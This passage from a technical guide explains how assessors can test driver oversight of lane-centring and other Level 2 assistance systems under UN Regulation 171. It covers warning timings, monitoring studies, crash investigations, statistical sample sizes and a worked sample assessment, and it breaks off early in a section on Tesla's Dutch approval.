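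How much false braking matters depends on how often it happens, which outsiders can rarely find out. MdynamiX notes that manufacturers collect driver assistance data on a large scale, but that independent authorities have no system for drawing conclusions from it. An assessor should ask the manufacturer how many interventions drivers overrode, and how many of those it judged to be false.

### When the system ends assistance itself

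A system may also have to stop assisting without a command from the driver. This can happen when it reaches an operating limit, detects a failure or no longer meets a condition for staying active, for instance because the driver has unfastened the seat belt. If the driver is repeatedly inattentive, the system may be unavailable for the rest of the trip.

The original text of Regulation 171 requires the system's assistance always to end in a way the driver can handle. After a failure, the system must reduce its assistance gradually if that is safe. If the failure affects the whole system, it must then switch off and show at least a visual warning. Under an additional rule for speed control, if emergency braking has stopped the car, the system may not drive off again until the driver takes some action.

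Suddenly handing steering back to the driver is dangerous in a bend. A car going round a curve with a radius of about 390 metres at 100 km/h needs a sideways acceleration of 2 m/s². If the steering assistance stops and the wheels straighten at once, the car moves away from the curve by ½ × 2 × t² metres after t seconds. With 0.8 metres between the car and the edge of the lane, it starts to leave the lane after about 0.9 seconds, by which time a driver whose hands were in their lap will hardly have reached the wheel.

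Now suppose the system reduces its steering evenly over four seconds. The car's distance from its intended path grows as t³/12, and it reaches the edge of the lane after about 2.1 seconds, more than twice the time available without the fade. That is still little time for a driver who was looking elsewhere, so the warning has to start when the fade does.

Reducing assistance gradually is the wrong response to some failures. If a fault makes the car steer towards oncoming traffic, four more seconds of assistance would make things worse. UNECE allows for this by requiring a gradual reduction only where it is safe. The manufacturer therefore has to distinguish between a system that has lost information, which can usefully hold its last course for a moment, and one that is producing wrong commands. This can be difficult with a neural network, since an error may look like normal output.

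The driver's off switch raises a similar conflict. A driver may press it because the system is steering badly and must stop steering immediately, or may press it absent-mindedly in the middle of a bend. UNECE requires the car to remain controllable while the system switches off, which favours a short fade-out of the steering even when the driver has pressed the switch. The driver can still overcome unwanted steering by turning the wheel, so the fade-out does little harm as long as this override works throughout.

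Hands-off driving leaves the least margin. If the car does not detect a boundary five seconds ahead, the 01 series requires an alert telling the driver to steer at once, unless the steering assistance will continue after the driver's hands are back on the wheel. Continuing the assistance is safer where possible, because the driver can take hold of a car that is still following the road.

Neither version sets a duration for the fade. The manufacturer chooses one and describes its strategy to the approval authority, so an assessor should ask how long drivers took to regain control in trials and whether they knew the assistance was about to end.

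## Checking that the driver is able to intervene

A clear status display and an off switch within easy reach do not help a driver who is reading a message when the lorry ahead stops. Using a control takes attention, which is part of what Sterz and colleagues call self-control. Assessments of sustained assistance therefore also cover whether the car checks that the driver is fit to intervene, and what it does if the driver is not.

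The older European rules, in UN Regulation 79, only required a car with lane centring to check for hands on the wheel. *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* (Mütze, 2024) explains that the first warning could come 15 seconds after the driver let go, and a red warning with a sound after 30. After another 30 seconds the system switched itself off. A car at 120 km/h travels two kilometres in that minute, and nobody is steering it at the end if the driver still hasn't taken the wheel.

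### Hands, eyes and the warning sequence

The original 2024 text of Regulation 171 requires the car to monitor both hands and gaze. Drivers are "motorically disengaged" when their hands are off the wheel and "visually disengaged" when they look away from every area relevant to driving at that moment. The manufacturer defines those areas but cannot include the dashboard. The car can use head posture if it cannot determine gaze, or if head posture reveals visual disengagement sooner.

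UNECE provides for four responses, which apply in full above 10 km/h:

- **Hands-on request:** a visual message, due once the driver's hands have been off the wheel for five seconds, or ten if the car can confirm that the driver is not looking away. Putting a hand on the wheel ends it.
- **Eyes-on request:** a visual message, normally with a sound or vibration, due after five seconds of looking away. Looking back ends it.
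- **Direct control alert:** a prominent instruction to take over the steering, or both steering and speed, immediately. Looking up is not enough to end it, because the driver has to take control without assistance.
- **Driver unavailability response:** the car brings itself to a safe stop.

A car that stops in a live highway lane creates a new hazard. Cars that offer driver-confirmed or system-initiated lane changes must therefore be able to move to a slower or emergency lane during an automatic stop on a highway, where this is possible and safe. Cars with simpler systems may stop where they are.

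The manufacturer may start the sequence at a later stage or skip stages. The table shows the slowest sequence that the original text allows for a driver who looks away and never looks back.

| Time since the driver looked away | Latest point for | Distance covered at 130 km/h |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 s | Eyes-on request | 181 m |
| 8 s | Stronger request, always with sound or vibration | 289 m |
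| 13 s | Direct control alert | 469 m |
| 18 s | Start of the automatic stop | 650 m |

The car is still moving at 18 seconds. If it then brakes at 3 m/s², it stops after another 12 seconds and 217 metres, which is 30 seconds and almost 870 metres after the driver looked away. The sequence for hands is longer, with up to 25 seconds before the automatic stop begins, or 30 if the driver is watching the road.

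Mütze objects most to the first five seconds. He cites a 2006 study of everyday driving in which glances of more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. *Study shows police reports undercount cellphone use before crashes*, from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), still uses a similar figure. Mütze wanted a limit of 3.5 seconds, or preferably two. But a two-second limit would produce many more requests, which could cause alarm fatigue.

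The rule for looking back at the road is also weak. A driver counts as watching again after looking at the road for as long as the situation requires, with a minimum of 0.2 seconds. Someone who repeatedly looked at a phone for 4.9 seconds and at the road for 0.2 seconds would be looking away 96% of the time without reaching the five-second limit. The original text requires the manufacturer to have strategies against such repeated glances but does not specify the details. An assessor should test this pattern in the car.

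### What later amendments changed

The 01 series allows hands-off driving on highways, so its requirements for the driver's visual attention had to be stricter. The figures in the table come from UNECE's *Proposal for the new 01 series of amendments* (2024). The parties amended the proposal before adopting it in March 2025, so an assessor should check each figure against the published text.

| | Original 2024 text | Proposed 01 series |
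| --- | --- | --- |
| First eyes-on request, hands-on driving | 5 s | 5 s |
| First eyes-on request, hands-off driving | No provisions | 5 s up to 60 km/h, falling to 3.5 s at 130 km/h |
| Driver looks away again soon after a request | Manufacturer's strategy | Immediate new request if the driver looks away for at least 1 s within the next 2 s |
| Lockout required after | More than one automatic stop | One automatic stop, two direct control alerts, or three escalated requests within 30 minutes |
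| Length of lockout | Rest of the trip | At least 30 minutes with the powertrain on |

Between 60 and 130 km/h, the hands-off limit in seconds is 5 − 1.5 × (v − 60) / 70, where v is the speed in km/h. At 100 km/h, the limit is about 4.1 seconds.

The later stages keep their timings, so the improvement is smaller than it looks. In the slowest hands-off sequence, 3.5 + 3 + 10 = 16.5 seconds pass before the automatic stop begins, and a car at 130 km/h travels about 596 metres in that time. The shorter limit mainly helps a driver who responds to the first request.

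The proposal changes the lockout rule more, making the lockout compulsory after one automatic stop. Under the original text, a driver could ignore every warning until the car began to stop, switch the system on again and do the same a second time before the lockout became compulsory. The 30 minutes of lockout count only while the powertrain is on, so the driver cannot clear it by restarting the car or waiting in a car park. The car must also prompt a locked-out driver to read the information material, at the latest when the driver switches off the powertrain.

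The proposal also requires a design that prevents drivers from satisfying a hands-on request by nudging the wheel without holding it. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the 02 series changes the monitoring and warning strategies again, so these timings should be checked before they are used in an assessment under that series. A draft UNECE supplement would also amend the original text's rules on visual disengagement and lockout.

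### Attention in everyday driving

Two studies by IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, each a month long, show how drivers respond to monitoring. In the first, described in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), 29 volunteers each drove a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. Researchers compared how often the drivers ate, groomed themselves or used electronics while driving on highways with and without Pilot Assist, Volvo's Level 2 system, which required hands on the wheel throughout.

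Volvo updated the software twice during the three years of data collection, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. All three did more of these distracting activities with Pilot Assist on. Two groups were more distracted with it on in the second half of the month than in the first. The third group, which had the improved attention reminders, did not get worse over time but was distracted more than 30% of the time from the start.

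That does not show that the better reminders failed, because the researchers had also changed their recruitment to favour people who drove a lot on highways, and could not say whether the software explained the differences. Drivers also chose when to switch the system on, and some may have done so because the road was quiet and they wanted to eat. In that case, the assistance did not cause all of the extra distraction.

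The second study followed 14 people who had never used a Level 2 system as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Autopilot monitored attention only by measuring the turning force on the wheel. Over just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, it issued 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every three miles. In about half of them, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but apparently was not moving it enough.

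The drivers quickly learned to give the sensor the input it required. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26%, while the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%. But in the seconds around each reminder, the drivers looked away more, and more often did other things or had both hands off the wheel. An assessor who counted only escalations would miss this. Many of the reminders went to people who were already holding the wheel, which probably helps explain why they treated nudging it as the task.

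Lockout did not deter everyone either. Only 72 warnings escalated, but 16 of those went through the whole sequence and locked the driver out for the rest of the trip. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. Fourteen people are too few to estimate how common repeated lockouts are, but an assessor should ask the manufacturer how many customers have them and what happens to those customers.

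Neither study measured crashes. IIHS (2024), which mainly examined BMW and Nissan vehicles, found little evidence in crash records and insurance data that partial automation prevents collisions. Manufacturers therefore have no obvious safety benefit to weigh against the distraction, although the finding does not mean that the systems cause crashes.

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025) sets out a plan for a larger study, covering more than 230 drivers of cars with Level 2 systems, each observed for up to 18 months. The study will compare driving with the system on and with it available but off. It will also examine whether people switch the system on because they are getting sleepy or plan to do something else, which may help separate the system's effects on drivers from their reasons for using it.

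### The IIHS safeguard ratings

IIHS also rates how well Level 2 systems keep drivers involved. Under its *automation safeguards test and rating protocol V1*, the driver's eyes must be on the road and their hands either on the wheel or ready to grab it. The table counts the results for the 14 systems in IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards*.

| | Good | Acceptable | Marginal | Poor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
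| Driver monitoring | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Attention reminders | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Emergency procedures | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Overall | 0 | 1 | 2 | 11 |

An assessor interested in attention should read the separate scores, because the overall rating does not reliably reflect how well a system monitors the driver. The two Ford systems had the best monitoring but were rated poor overall, and their lowest mark was for allowing assistance while other safety features were off. General Motors' Super Cruise was rated marginal overall despite poor monitoring, because its reminders and emergency procedures were good.

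The tests also show how monitoring fails. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* reports that the Ford systems immediately issued alerts when testers covered the camera or the driver's face, but did not detect when the driver's hands were busy with something else. BMW's system detected when the driver's hands were off the wheel, but not when its camera was blocked. The Mercedes-Benz system had no driver-monitoring camera.

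Whether the driver's hands are free matters more once hands-off driving is legal. In the proposed 01 series, the paragraph on withholding hands-on requests focuses on where the driver is looking and includes no separate test of whether the hands are free. A driver with a coffee in one hand and a sandwich in the other could watch the road and still take too long to steer. IIHS's test is stricter on this point, and an assessor could use it for any hands-off system.

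These ratings cover model years up to 2024 and are not a substitute for tests of current cars. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International notes, for instance, that Tesla's two systems ran software from before the company's December 2023 recall.

### Crash investigations and the Autopilot recall

American investigators have repeatedly found that driver inattention contributed to crashes involving Level 2 systems. On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X with Autopilot on steered out of its lane in Mountain View, California, and hit a highway barrier at about 114 km/h, killing the driver. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that a game on the driver's phone had probably distracted him and that he had relied too much on Autopilot. It also criticised Tesla's driver monitoring as ineffective, though it cannot order recalls.

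The car had detected no hands on the wheel for the six seconds before the impact. The original text of Regulation 171 would have required a hands-on request about one second before the impact. Earlier warnings might have helped, but the car went wrong so quickly that only a driver who was already watching had a good chance of correcting it.

In April 2024, NHTSA found that 467 of the 956 reported Tesla crashes it had examined were relevant to its Autopilot investigation. In 211 of those, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. Among the crashes NHTSA analysed in more detail, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds in 59, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those.

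Those figures show that many of the drivers had time to act, so an earlier and more effective attention warning could plausibly have helped them. They do not show how often Autopilot users crash compared with other drivers, because they come from reported crashes and have no comparison group.

Tesla tried to address this with a software update in its December 2023 recall. The update made visual alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers used Autosteer away from suitable roads, and could suspend drivers from Autosteer if they repeatedly failed to stay attentive. Tesla did not replace any hardware, so older cars without a cabin camera still relied largely on the steering wheel to detect whether the driver was attentive.

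When NHTSA closed its defect investigation in April 2024, it opened a separate inquiry into whether the recall had worked. It cited its own preliminary test results and crashes in cars that had already received the update. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Opening an inquiry does not prove that the remedy failed, but the last objection is hard to answer because drivers who find a safeguard inconvenient are the most likely to switch it off. An assessor should list every monitoring setting that the driver can change and run the tests with the least protective combination.

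### Sleeping drivers and wandering minds

Reports in 2026 described videos of drivers who appeared to be asleep in moving cars with driver assistance switched on. These videos suggest testing whether monitoring can detect a sleeping driver, which a simple check of head position could fail to do. They cannot show how often monitoring misses a sleeping driver, and they rarely show which software the car was running.

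A driver in dark sunglasses could fall asleep with their head against the headrest. The camera cannot see the driver's eyes, so the car relies on head posture instead, and the head is still facing the road. The original text of Regulation 171 partly covers this case by requiring the car, after a long period without driver input, to assess whether the driver is disengaged, for example by checking for drowsiness. It sets no time for that check, and a hand resting on the wheel could make a sleeping driver look engaged.

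For hands-off driving, the proposed 01 series adds a check for a gaze or head position that has not moved for a "significant period". Attentive drivers regularly look at their mirrors and other traffic, so a fixed stare is a reasonable warning sign. The manufacturer chooses the length of this period and must explain the choice to the approval authority.

Even this check cannot detect when a driver's mind is wandering, as UNECE admits. A driver planning a difficult conversation may keep glancing at the mirrors out of habit, and so also pass the check for a fixed stare.

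Giving drivers something to do may work better than trying to measure their thoughts. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports that drivers are more inclined to take an active role if the system lets them share the steering. Lane centring that allows small steering corrections keeps the driver's hands and eyes involved in the same task. Hands-off driving loses this advantage and makes supervision depend more on the camera.

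### The EU distraction warning

Since July 2026, the EU has required every new car to have an advanced driver distraction warning system, whether or not the car offers lane centring. The system detects when the driver looks away for too long and warns them, but it does not slow or stop the car.

According to Mütze, the EU requires a car to warn a distracted driver within 3.5 seconds at speeds above 50 km/h, with up to 1.5 seconds more in exceptional situations. Between 20 and 50 km/h the limit is six seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 83 metres. Mütze considers the longer limit at lower speeds backwards, because cars at those speeds are often on streets with cyclists and children. UNECE's five-second limit for driver control assistance systems (DCAS) began as a simplification of the EU's higher-speed rule, but it gives every driver the extra time that the EU reserved for exceptional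 situations.

The EU rule is weaker on what a car must detect. Mütze explains that a car can meet the minimum by recognising long looks towards the driver's lap or feet, without reacting to looks at the dashboard, where drivers use touchscreens and often mount their phones. He expects systems that do only the minimum to be "virtually useless". Regulation 171 is stricter because ETSC persuaded the drafters not to count the dashboard as relevant to driving.

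The two rules can produce inconsistent results in the same car. A driver could scroll through a playlist on the central screen without any warning while lane centring is off, but the car would have to warn them after five seconds if it were on. If the driver looks at a phone in their lap at motorway speed, the EU warning is due first. The manufacturer can avoid this by always using the wider detection area and the shorter time limit.

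The gap may spread beyond Europe because UNECE's vehicle regulation forum has adopted a UN regulation on distraction warnings based on the EU rule, with 35 parties in favour and none against, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems*. A certificate under either rule is therefore no evidence that a car meets the monitoring requirements of Regulation 171, and an assessor should ask for separate results with the assistance on and off.

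## How an assessor tests these requirements

An assessor cannot directly test a rule such as "the driver must know whether the car is steering". The assessor first has to choose a situation, such as lane markings that end without warning, and then decide what evidence to collect and which result counts as a failure. In this case, the evidence could be video of drivers' hands, and the system could pass if every driver is steering before a tyre leaves the lane.

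The assessor should write down the pass condition before seeing any results. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* warns that an organisation can, in hindsight, defend almost any oversight arrangement as the best possible.

An engineer can use instruments to check the requirements that concern only the car, but requirements about what drivers know, notice or do have to be tested with drivers. Type approval under UN Regulation 171 covers the car much more thoroughly than the driver.

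### Auditing the safety file

In the original 2024 text, UNECE has the approval authority inspect the manufacturer's safety analysis at the level of the whole vehicle and then at the level of the system. The vehicle-level analysis has to consider malfunctions, cyberattacks, foreseeable misuse, deliberate modification, and cases where a fault-free system misjudges its surroundings. For the system level, UNECE suggests several methods:

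- Failure mode and effect analysis starts with a part that fails and traces the consequences.
- Fault tree analysis starts with the accident and works back to its possible causes.
- System-theoretic process analysis looks for unsafe commands from any controller, including the driver.

System-theoretic process analysis suits driver oversight best because it lets engineers treat a driver's mistaken belief about which mode the system is in as a cause of hazards and design against it. If the file contains only the other two methods, the assessor should ask where the manufacturer analysed this mode confusion.

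The authority then checks some of the analysis on the car. It must simulate a failure in at least one unit, and its checks must include effects on controllability and on what the driver sees and hears. It does not test simultaneous failures. A typical check would be to cut the camera's signal, but this reveals little about what happens when the camera works and the neural network misreads a line of tar. An assessor should therefore add at least one test without a simulated failure.

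A system can miss a requirement worded "shall aim to" or "shall be designed to" and still pass, but the manufacturer has to explain why and show that the system remains free from unreasonable risk. UNECE defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than in a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations "within the system boundaries". Limiting the comparison to those boundaries is a weakness, because drivers may be in the most danger when they don't know that the car has left them. The manufacturer's explanations list the failures that the authority accepted, so they are worth reading closely.

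The file must also contain evidence that the driver monitoring and its warnings are effective, but the original text does not say what kind of evidence or how much. A draft supplement would define "Evidence", according to GlobalAutoRegs, and add safety management processes that apply once cars are on the road. The United Kingdom also proposed that manufacturers show at least every three years that their safety management still complies.

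### Track and road tests

The track tests check the capabilities the manufacturer declared. A base test repeats a standard scenario, such as a stationary car ahead on a straight road. Extended tests use a different type of vehicle, a larger offset or another speed to show whether the system's behaviour changes unreasonably.

UNECE requires at least two runs of each base test. If one of them fails, the authority repeats the test once, and the car passes if two runs succeed. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, the car passes with probability p² + 2p²(1 − p).

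| Success rate in a single run | Chance of passing the base test |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 78% |
| 90% | 97% |

A system that fails three times in ten will therefore usually pass. UNECE partly addresses this by also requiring the manufacturer to document a success rate of at least 90%, and the authority may ask for more runs. An assessor should ask to see every run the manufacturer made to establish that rate, including any it discarded.

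In the lane-keeping test, for example, the authority bases the test conditions on the maximum sideways acceleration the manufacturer declares. If that is 3 m/s², the authority first has the car follow a bend that needs 80 to 90% of it, which for a radius of 300 metres means driving at about 97 to 102 km/h. It then picks a speed and radius that would need more than 3.3 m/s², which means more than about 113 km/h in the same bend, to see what the car does when it takes a bend too fast.

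Nobody applies force to the steering wheel during these runs. The test rules require that the driver's input not affect the outcome, which is right for measuring the system but leaves the driver's part untested. The annex sets no standard scenario for override, driver information, misuse or controllability. The manufacturer and the authority agree on one, so two authorities may test the same requirement differently. The annex also doesn't require ordinary drivers to take part. An assessor could repeat the test in which the car enters a bend too fast, with members of the public at the wheel, and record when each noticed that the car needed help.

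The authority also conducts or witnesses a drive on public roads. It chooses the route and time of day, and has to include difficult stretches such as tight bends, changes in visibility and places where a system boundary ends suddenly. The drive can reveal a confusing status display at a motorway exit, for example. It excludes safety-critical and failure scenarios, so an assessor has to use a track or simulator to study the reaction to a sudden failure.

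### Algorithms that do not repeat themselves

Two runs are particularly weak evidence about a neural network, because its output can differ between runs that look identical. The 2026 draft for the original text would address this problem by adding a paragraph 4.2.2.2, on "non-repeatable outcomes", to the annex on physical tests. The draft supplement to the 01 series also addresses it. An assessor should check the result of the November 2026 vote on both drafts before relying on either.

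Whatever the requirement's wording, the assessor can calculate the minimum success rate that a run of successes supports. If the true success rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is pⁿ. At the usual 95% confidence level, the assessor can rule out any value of p for which that chance is below 5%. Two successes in two trials rule out only success rates below about 22%, since 0.22² is roughly 0.05. Showing a rate of at least 90% takes 29 successes in a row.

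Few laboratories will run every scenario 29 times on a track, so simulation is the practical alternative. UNECE permits it if the manufacturer shows that the simulation is credible, including how accurately it reproduces measurements from the real car. But running an identical simulation 29 times may give the same result each time and provide no more evidence than one run. The runs have to vary as real driving conditions do, in sun angle, wear on the markings and position in the lane.

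A rule on repeatability could also give manufacturers an excuse for failed runs. If a car fails to detect a pedestrian in one run out of three, the manufacturer may attribute it to normal variation, but drivers will encounter that variation too. The assessor should count every failed run unless something was wrong with the test itself, such as a dummy that fell over.

### How many drivers a controllability test needs

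The same calculation applies to drivers. Suppose 20 people each experience an unexpected steering error, and all keep the car in its lane. If only 85% of drivers could do so, the chance of 20 successes would be 0.85²⁰, or about 4%. The assessor can therefore conclude, at 95% confidence, that at least 85% of drivers would keep the car in its lane.

| Share of drivers who can cope | Drivers needed if all succeed | Drivers needed if one fails |
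| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 85% | 19 | 30 |
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 |

Twenty is a common sample size because, under ISO 26262 guidance, 20 successes out of 20 count as support for the middle controllability class. That class applies when at least 90% of drivers can be assumed to avoid harm, but a test with 20 people is too small to show that rate. Showing the 99% rate for the top class would take about 300 people, so manufacturers generally have to support that class with other arguments, such as a steering force so low that almost anyone can resist it.

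Whether 85% is enough depends on how often the event happens. If 100,000 cars each make the steering error once a year, drivers could still fail to correct it almost 15,000 times a year, even with a test result of 20 out of 20. Most of those cases might end harmlessly on an empty road, but an assessor should estimate their number before accepting the result.

The formula also assumes that the participants resemble the drivers who will use the car and that each result is independent. Both assumptions fail easily:

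- Ten people who each face the error twice do not count as 20 drivers, because the second error no longer surprises them.
- The manufacturer's own test drivers are more skilled than its customers.
- People in a study expect something to happen, so they probably pay more attention than they would on the way home from work.
- A group of 20 that includes only two people over 70 says almost nothing about older drivers.

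An assessor can make participants less likely to expect the error by letting them drive uneventfully for half an hour or more beforehand. Each participant can then be properly surprised only once, which is the main reason such trials cost so much.

The manufacturer also has to fix the sample size in advance. If it plans for 29 drivers, sees one fail and then adds 17 to reach 46, it has had two chances to pass, so the confidence is lower than 95%.

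### Reports from cars in use

Cars in everyday use cover far more driving than any trial. Under the original text of Regulation 171, a manufacturer that learns of a safety-critical occurrence must notify the authority as soon as practical if the system was on at the time or in the five seconds before. This duty therefore covers a crash in which the driver switched lane centring off in alarm three seconds earlier. The manufacturer must then investigate whether the system was involved and propose a remedy if it probably was.

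At least once a year, the manufacturer also reports:

- safety-critical occurrences it knows of
- the number of equipped cars and the distance they covered with the system active and in passive mode
- automatic stops after a driver failed to respond
- deactivations by the system, separated into failures, exceeded boundaries and other causes
- the share of distance driven with the speed set above the limit that the system had determined.

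Boundary deactivations are the most useful figure for assessing mode awareness. If the system deactivates at a boundary 200 times per 1,000 km, drivers have to notice a change every five kilometres on average, and the assessor should closely examine how the car signals it. The list of data does not include overrides, attention requests or lockouts, although the authority and the manufacturer can agree on additional data. An assessor outside the approval process can ask for the same figures.

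If a manufacturer reports no crashes over a distance D, the crash rate is below about 3/D at 95% confidence, so 30 million kilometres without a safety-critical occurrence shows a rate below one per 10 million kilometres. This holds only if the manufacturer hears of every crash. It may never hear of one in which a car without a data connection hits a barrier and goes to an independent workshop.

UNECE relies on this monitoring to improve the rules. In the introduction to the 01 series, it acknowledges that the regulation is based on data from a limited number of vehicles and provides for continuous review as more data arrive. If the reports omit driver behavior, the review will have little information about driver oversight.

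### The German audit requirements for AI

Type approval examines the vehicle and its system but has no specific procedure for neural networks. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI, not the British standards body) worked with the car-parts supplier ZF and the testing company TÜViT to try to fill that gap. BSI's *AIMobilityAuditPrep* (2022) describes the aim as generic requirements, test methods and tools for the risks of AI in cars.

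*Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications*, by Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues, describes the project's 50 requirements, which cover performance, robustness, explainability, external monitoring and documentation over the system's whole life. The researchers left out fairness and privacy. They adapted existing safety and security standards and graded each requirement by ISO 26262 risk class as highly recommended, recommended or "not recommended". The last label is misleading because the corresponding symbol in ISO 26262 means that the standard makes no recommendation for or against a method.

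They also rated how easily an auditor can test each requirement, how much work it takes to adapt it to a particular function, and whether the auditor needs measurements or documents. The three requirements they use as worked examples are all highly recommended in every risk class.

| Requirement | Testability | Work to make it specific | What the auditor examines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7: Performance stays within the allowed worst-case error | High | Major | Measurements |
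| 30: Training, test and evaluation data are independent of one another | High | Minor | Documents and other evidence |
| 33: Explanations of the model's decisions help to compare it with the intended design | Medium | Minor | Measurements and evidence |

A test can be hard to set up even when the requirement has a high testability rating. For lane centring, requirement 7 might limit how far the network may misplace a lane marking in rain or low sun. Measuring the error against a set limit is straightforward, but the right limit depends on how large a steering error drivers can correct. Only a trial with drivers can establish that.

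None of the five areas concerns whether a driver understands the system or can take over from it. The driver matters mainly to the risk class, which takes controllability into account. But driver monitoring is one of the ten uses of AI that Alagarswamy and colleagues considered, so an auditor could apply the requirements to the network that monitors the driver's eyes. For requirement 30, for instance, the auditor would test that network on faces that were not in its training data.

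The researchers tested three requirements on a network that recognises traffic signs. They wanted a simple case for a first audit, and their assistant only shows signs to the driver, without changing the car's speed. The trial therefore supports using the requirements to audit a network, but it did not cover a function that a driver may have to override. An assessor of driver assistance can use the requirements to assess the AI but needs other checks for the person supervising it.

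### How Euro NCAP scores driver engagement

Euro NCAP does give the driver's side its own score. Since 2020 it has graded motorway assistance separately from its crash-test stars, and its assessment of driver engagement covers four areas:

- **Consumer information:** whether the system's name, the manual and the advertising make clear that it only assists.
- **System status:** whether the car shows clearly what is switched on and active, and signals changes.
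- **Driver monitoring:** how the car checks that the driver is involved, and what it does if the driver does not respond.
- **Driving collaboration:** whether the driver can steer along with the system, for example around a pothole, without having to fight it and without switching it off.

A separate score covers how well the car steers and controls its speed. Under the 2020 scheme, only the lower of the two scores counted towards the grade. The Tesla Model 3 scored 87 out of 100 for assistance that year but 36 for driver engagement, so it received 36. An average would have given it more than 61. Taking the lower score is the better method, because good assistance does not make up for a driver losing track of what the system is doing.

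Euro NCAP adds up the points within driver engagement, so a good manual can partly make up for weak monitoring. The scoring is done by trained testers who know what to look for on the display. A high score therefore means the car has good features for keeping drivers involved, but it doesn't measure how many drivers stay involved. Euro NCAP reorganised its main rating in 2026, so assessors who borrow its criteria should take the points and thresholds from the version in force and record which version they used.

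### Checklists and trials with users

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes methods ranging from checklists to experiments. A checklist might include whether a stop button exists, or whether the overseer has been trained on the system's limits. Checklists are quick and cheap to use, and two auditors are likely to reach the same answer. But a system can pass a checklist even if the oversight does not work. Checklists also have no natural end, since one could always add items on the overseer's skills, working hours or surroundings.

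In an experiment, people oversee the system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect its errors and intervene correctly. This measures what the law is meant to achieve, but it is expensive and needs specialists in human behaviour. The results may not apply in another setting, and it is unclear how often to repeat the study as the system is updated.

Assessors would do best to choose the method by the kind of claim they are testing. If the claim is about the car, a checklist or a measurement is enough. If the manufacturer's safety case assumes that drivers will know, notice or do something, the manufacturer should have to show it in tests with drivers. One proposal in the research literature is to combine the methods, for instance by adding an experiment when a checklist gives no clear result. For cars, this rule would miss the worst cases, because a checklist item such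 as "Is there a visible status symbol?" can have a clear answer even if drivers overlook the symbol.

That rule also limits how much testing is needed. Most of Regulation 171's requirements concern the car, and the rest of the argument usually depends on a handful of assumptions about drivers. The assessor can list those assumptions from the safety file and test the ones that could kill someone if they were wrong. After an update, the assessor needs to repeat the software tests whenever the manufacturer has retrained the network, but the driver trials only if the update changes what drivers see, feel or have to do.

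Small manufacturers could object that even this is too much, and the researchers also worry that unclear or costly rules burden small firms most. Manufacturers that buy the same system could share a trial if their displays and controls are the same.

### A sample assessment

The table shows a possible assessment of a hypothetical lane-centring function. The function works together with speed control on highways, from 60 to 130 km/h, and requires hands on the wheel. A neural network locates the lane markings using one camera. Each trial uses 29 new participants who have never driven the car. All the results are invented.

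| Requirement | Check | Pass condition | Invented result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Documentation | Participants receive the car as a buyer would; a week later they explain what happens when lane markings disappear | All 29 know that they must steer | 24 of 29: fail |
| Mode awareness | On a track, the markings end without notice after 40 quiet minutes | All 29 are steering before a tyre leaves the lane | 29 of 29: pass |
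| Driver override | Engineers measure the force at the wheel rim at three speeds, in both directions, on straights and in bends | Never more than 50 N | Highest value 41 N: pass |
| Deactivation | Engineers press the off switch in every mode, then restart the car | The function goes off and stays off every time, and no other continuous assistance takes over | 60 of 60: pass |
| Driver monitoring | Testers look into their laps by day and night, with and without sunglasses | An eyes-on request within 5 seconds every time | Late in 3 of 40 runs, all with sunglasses: fail |
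| Controllability | In a simulator, the network mistakes a line of tar for a lane marking | All 29 keep the car in its lane | 28 of 29: fail |
| Lane detection | The network processes 299 varied recordings that the manufacturer did not use in training | No marking misplaced by more than the declared limit | 299 of 299: pass |
| Use on the road | The assessor reviews the annual report, overrides and lockouts | No sign of repeated mode errors or ignored warnings | No data yet: open |

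The pass conditions for override, deactivation and driver monitoring come from Regulation 171. The assessor sets the others and should say so in the report to the manufacturer. The report should also name the series of amendments used, because conditions can change. For example, the draft supplement to the 01 series would bar a car from starting a manoeuvre once the driver has been disengaged for more than two seconds.

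A tally of four passes and three failures would not show how the results affect one another. The documentation failure is less serious than it looks, because even participants who knew nothing of the manual took over in time when the markings ended. The manufacturer should still improve the explanation, perhaps with a short lesson on first use.

The controllability failure matters more. With one failure among 29 drivers, the trial supports a claim that about 85% of drivers would cope, below the 90% that the assessor wanted. Better status information would not have helped, because the network had detected no problem and the car showed a green symbol throughout. The manufacturer could limit how sharply the function steers on straight roads and repeat the trial with 29 new people. The assessor has good reason to withhold a positive result until the manufacturer has done that and fixed the monitoring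 of drivers in sunglasses.

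## The dispute over approving Tesla's supervised driving system in Europe

In April 2026 the Netherlands became the first EU country to approve Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which the company now sells in Europe as Tesla Assisted Driving. The system steers, brakes and accelerates in towns and on motorways, and the driver may take both hands off the wheel. Existing vehicle rules were not written for a system that relies so heavily on deep learning, yet the driver has to supervise it and remains responsible. Much of the evidence on whether drivers can supervise it is confidential.

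### What RDW approved

On 10 April the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, issued a European type approval for Tesla's supervised driving system that was at first valid only in the Netherlands. RDW classes the system as driver assistance and stresses that the car is not self-driving. RDW tested the system for more than 18 months on its own track and on public roads.

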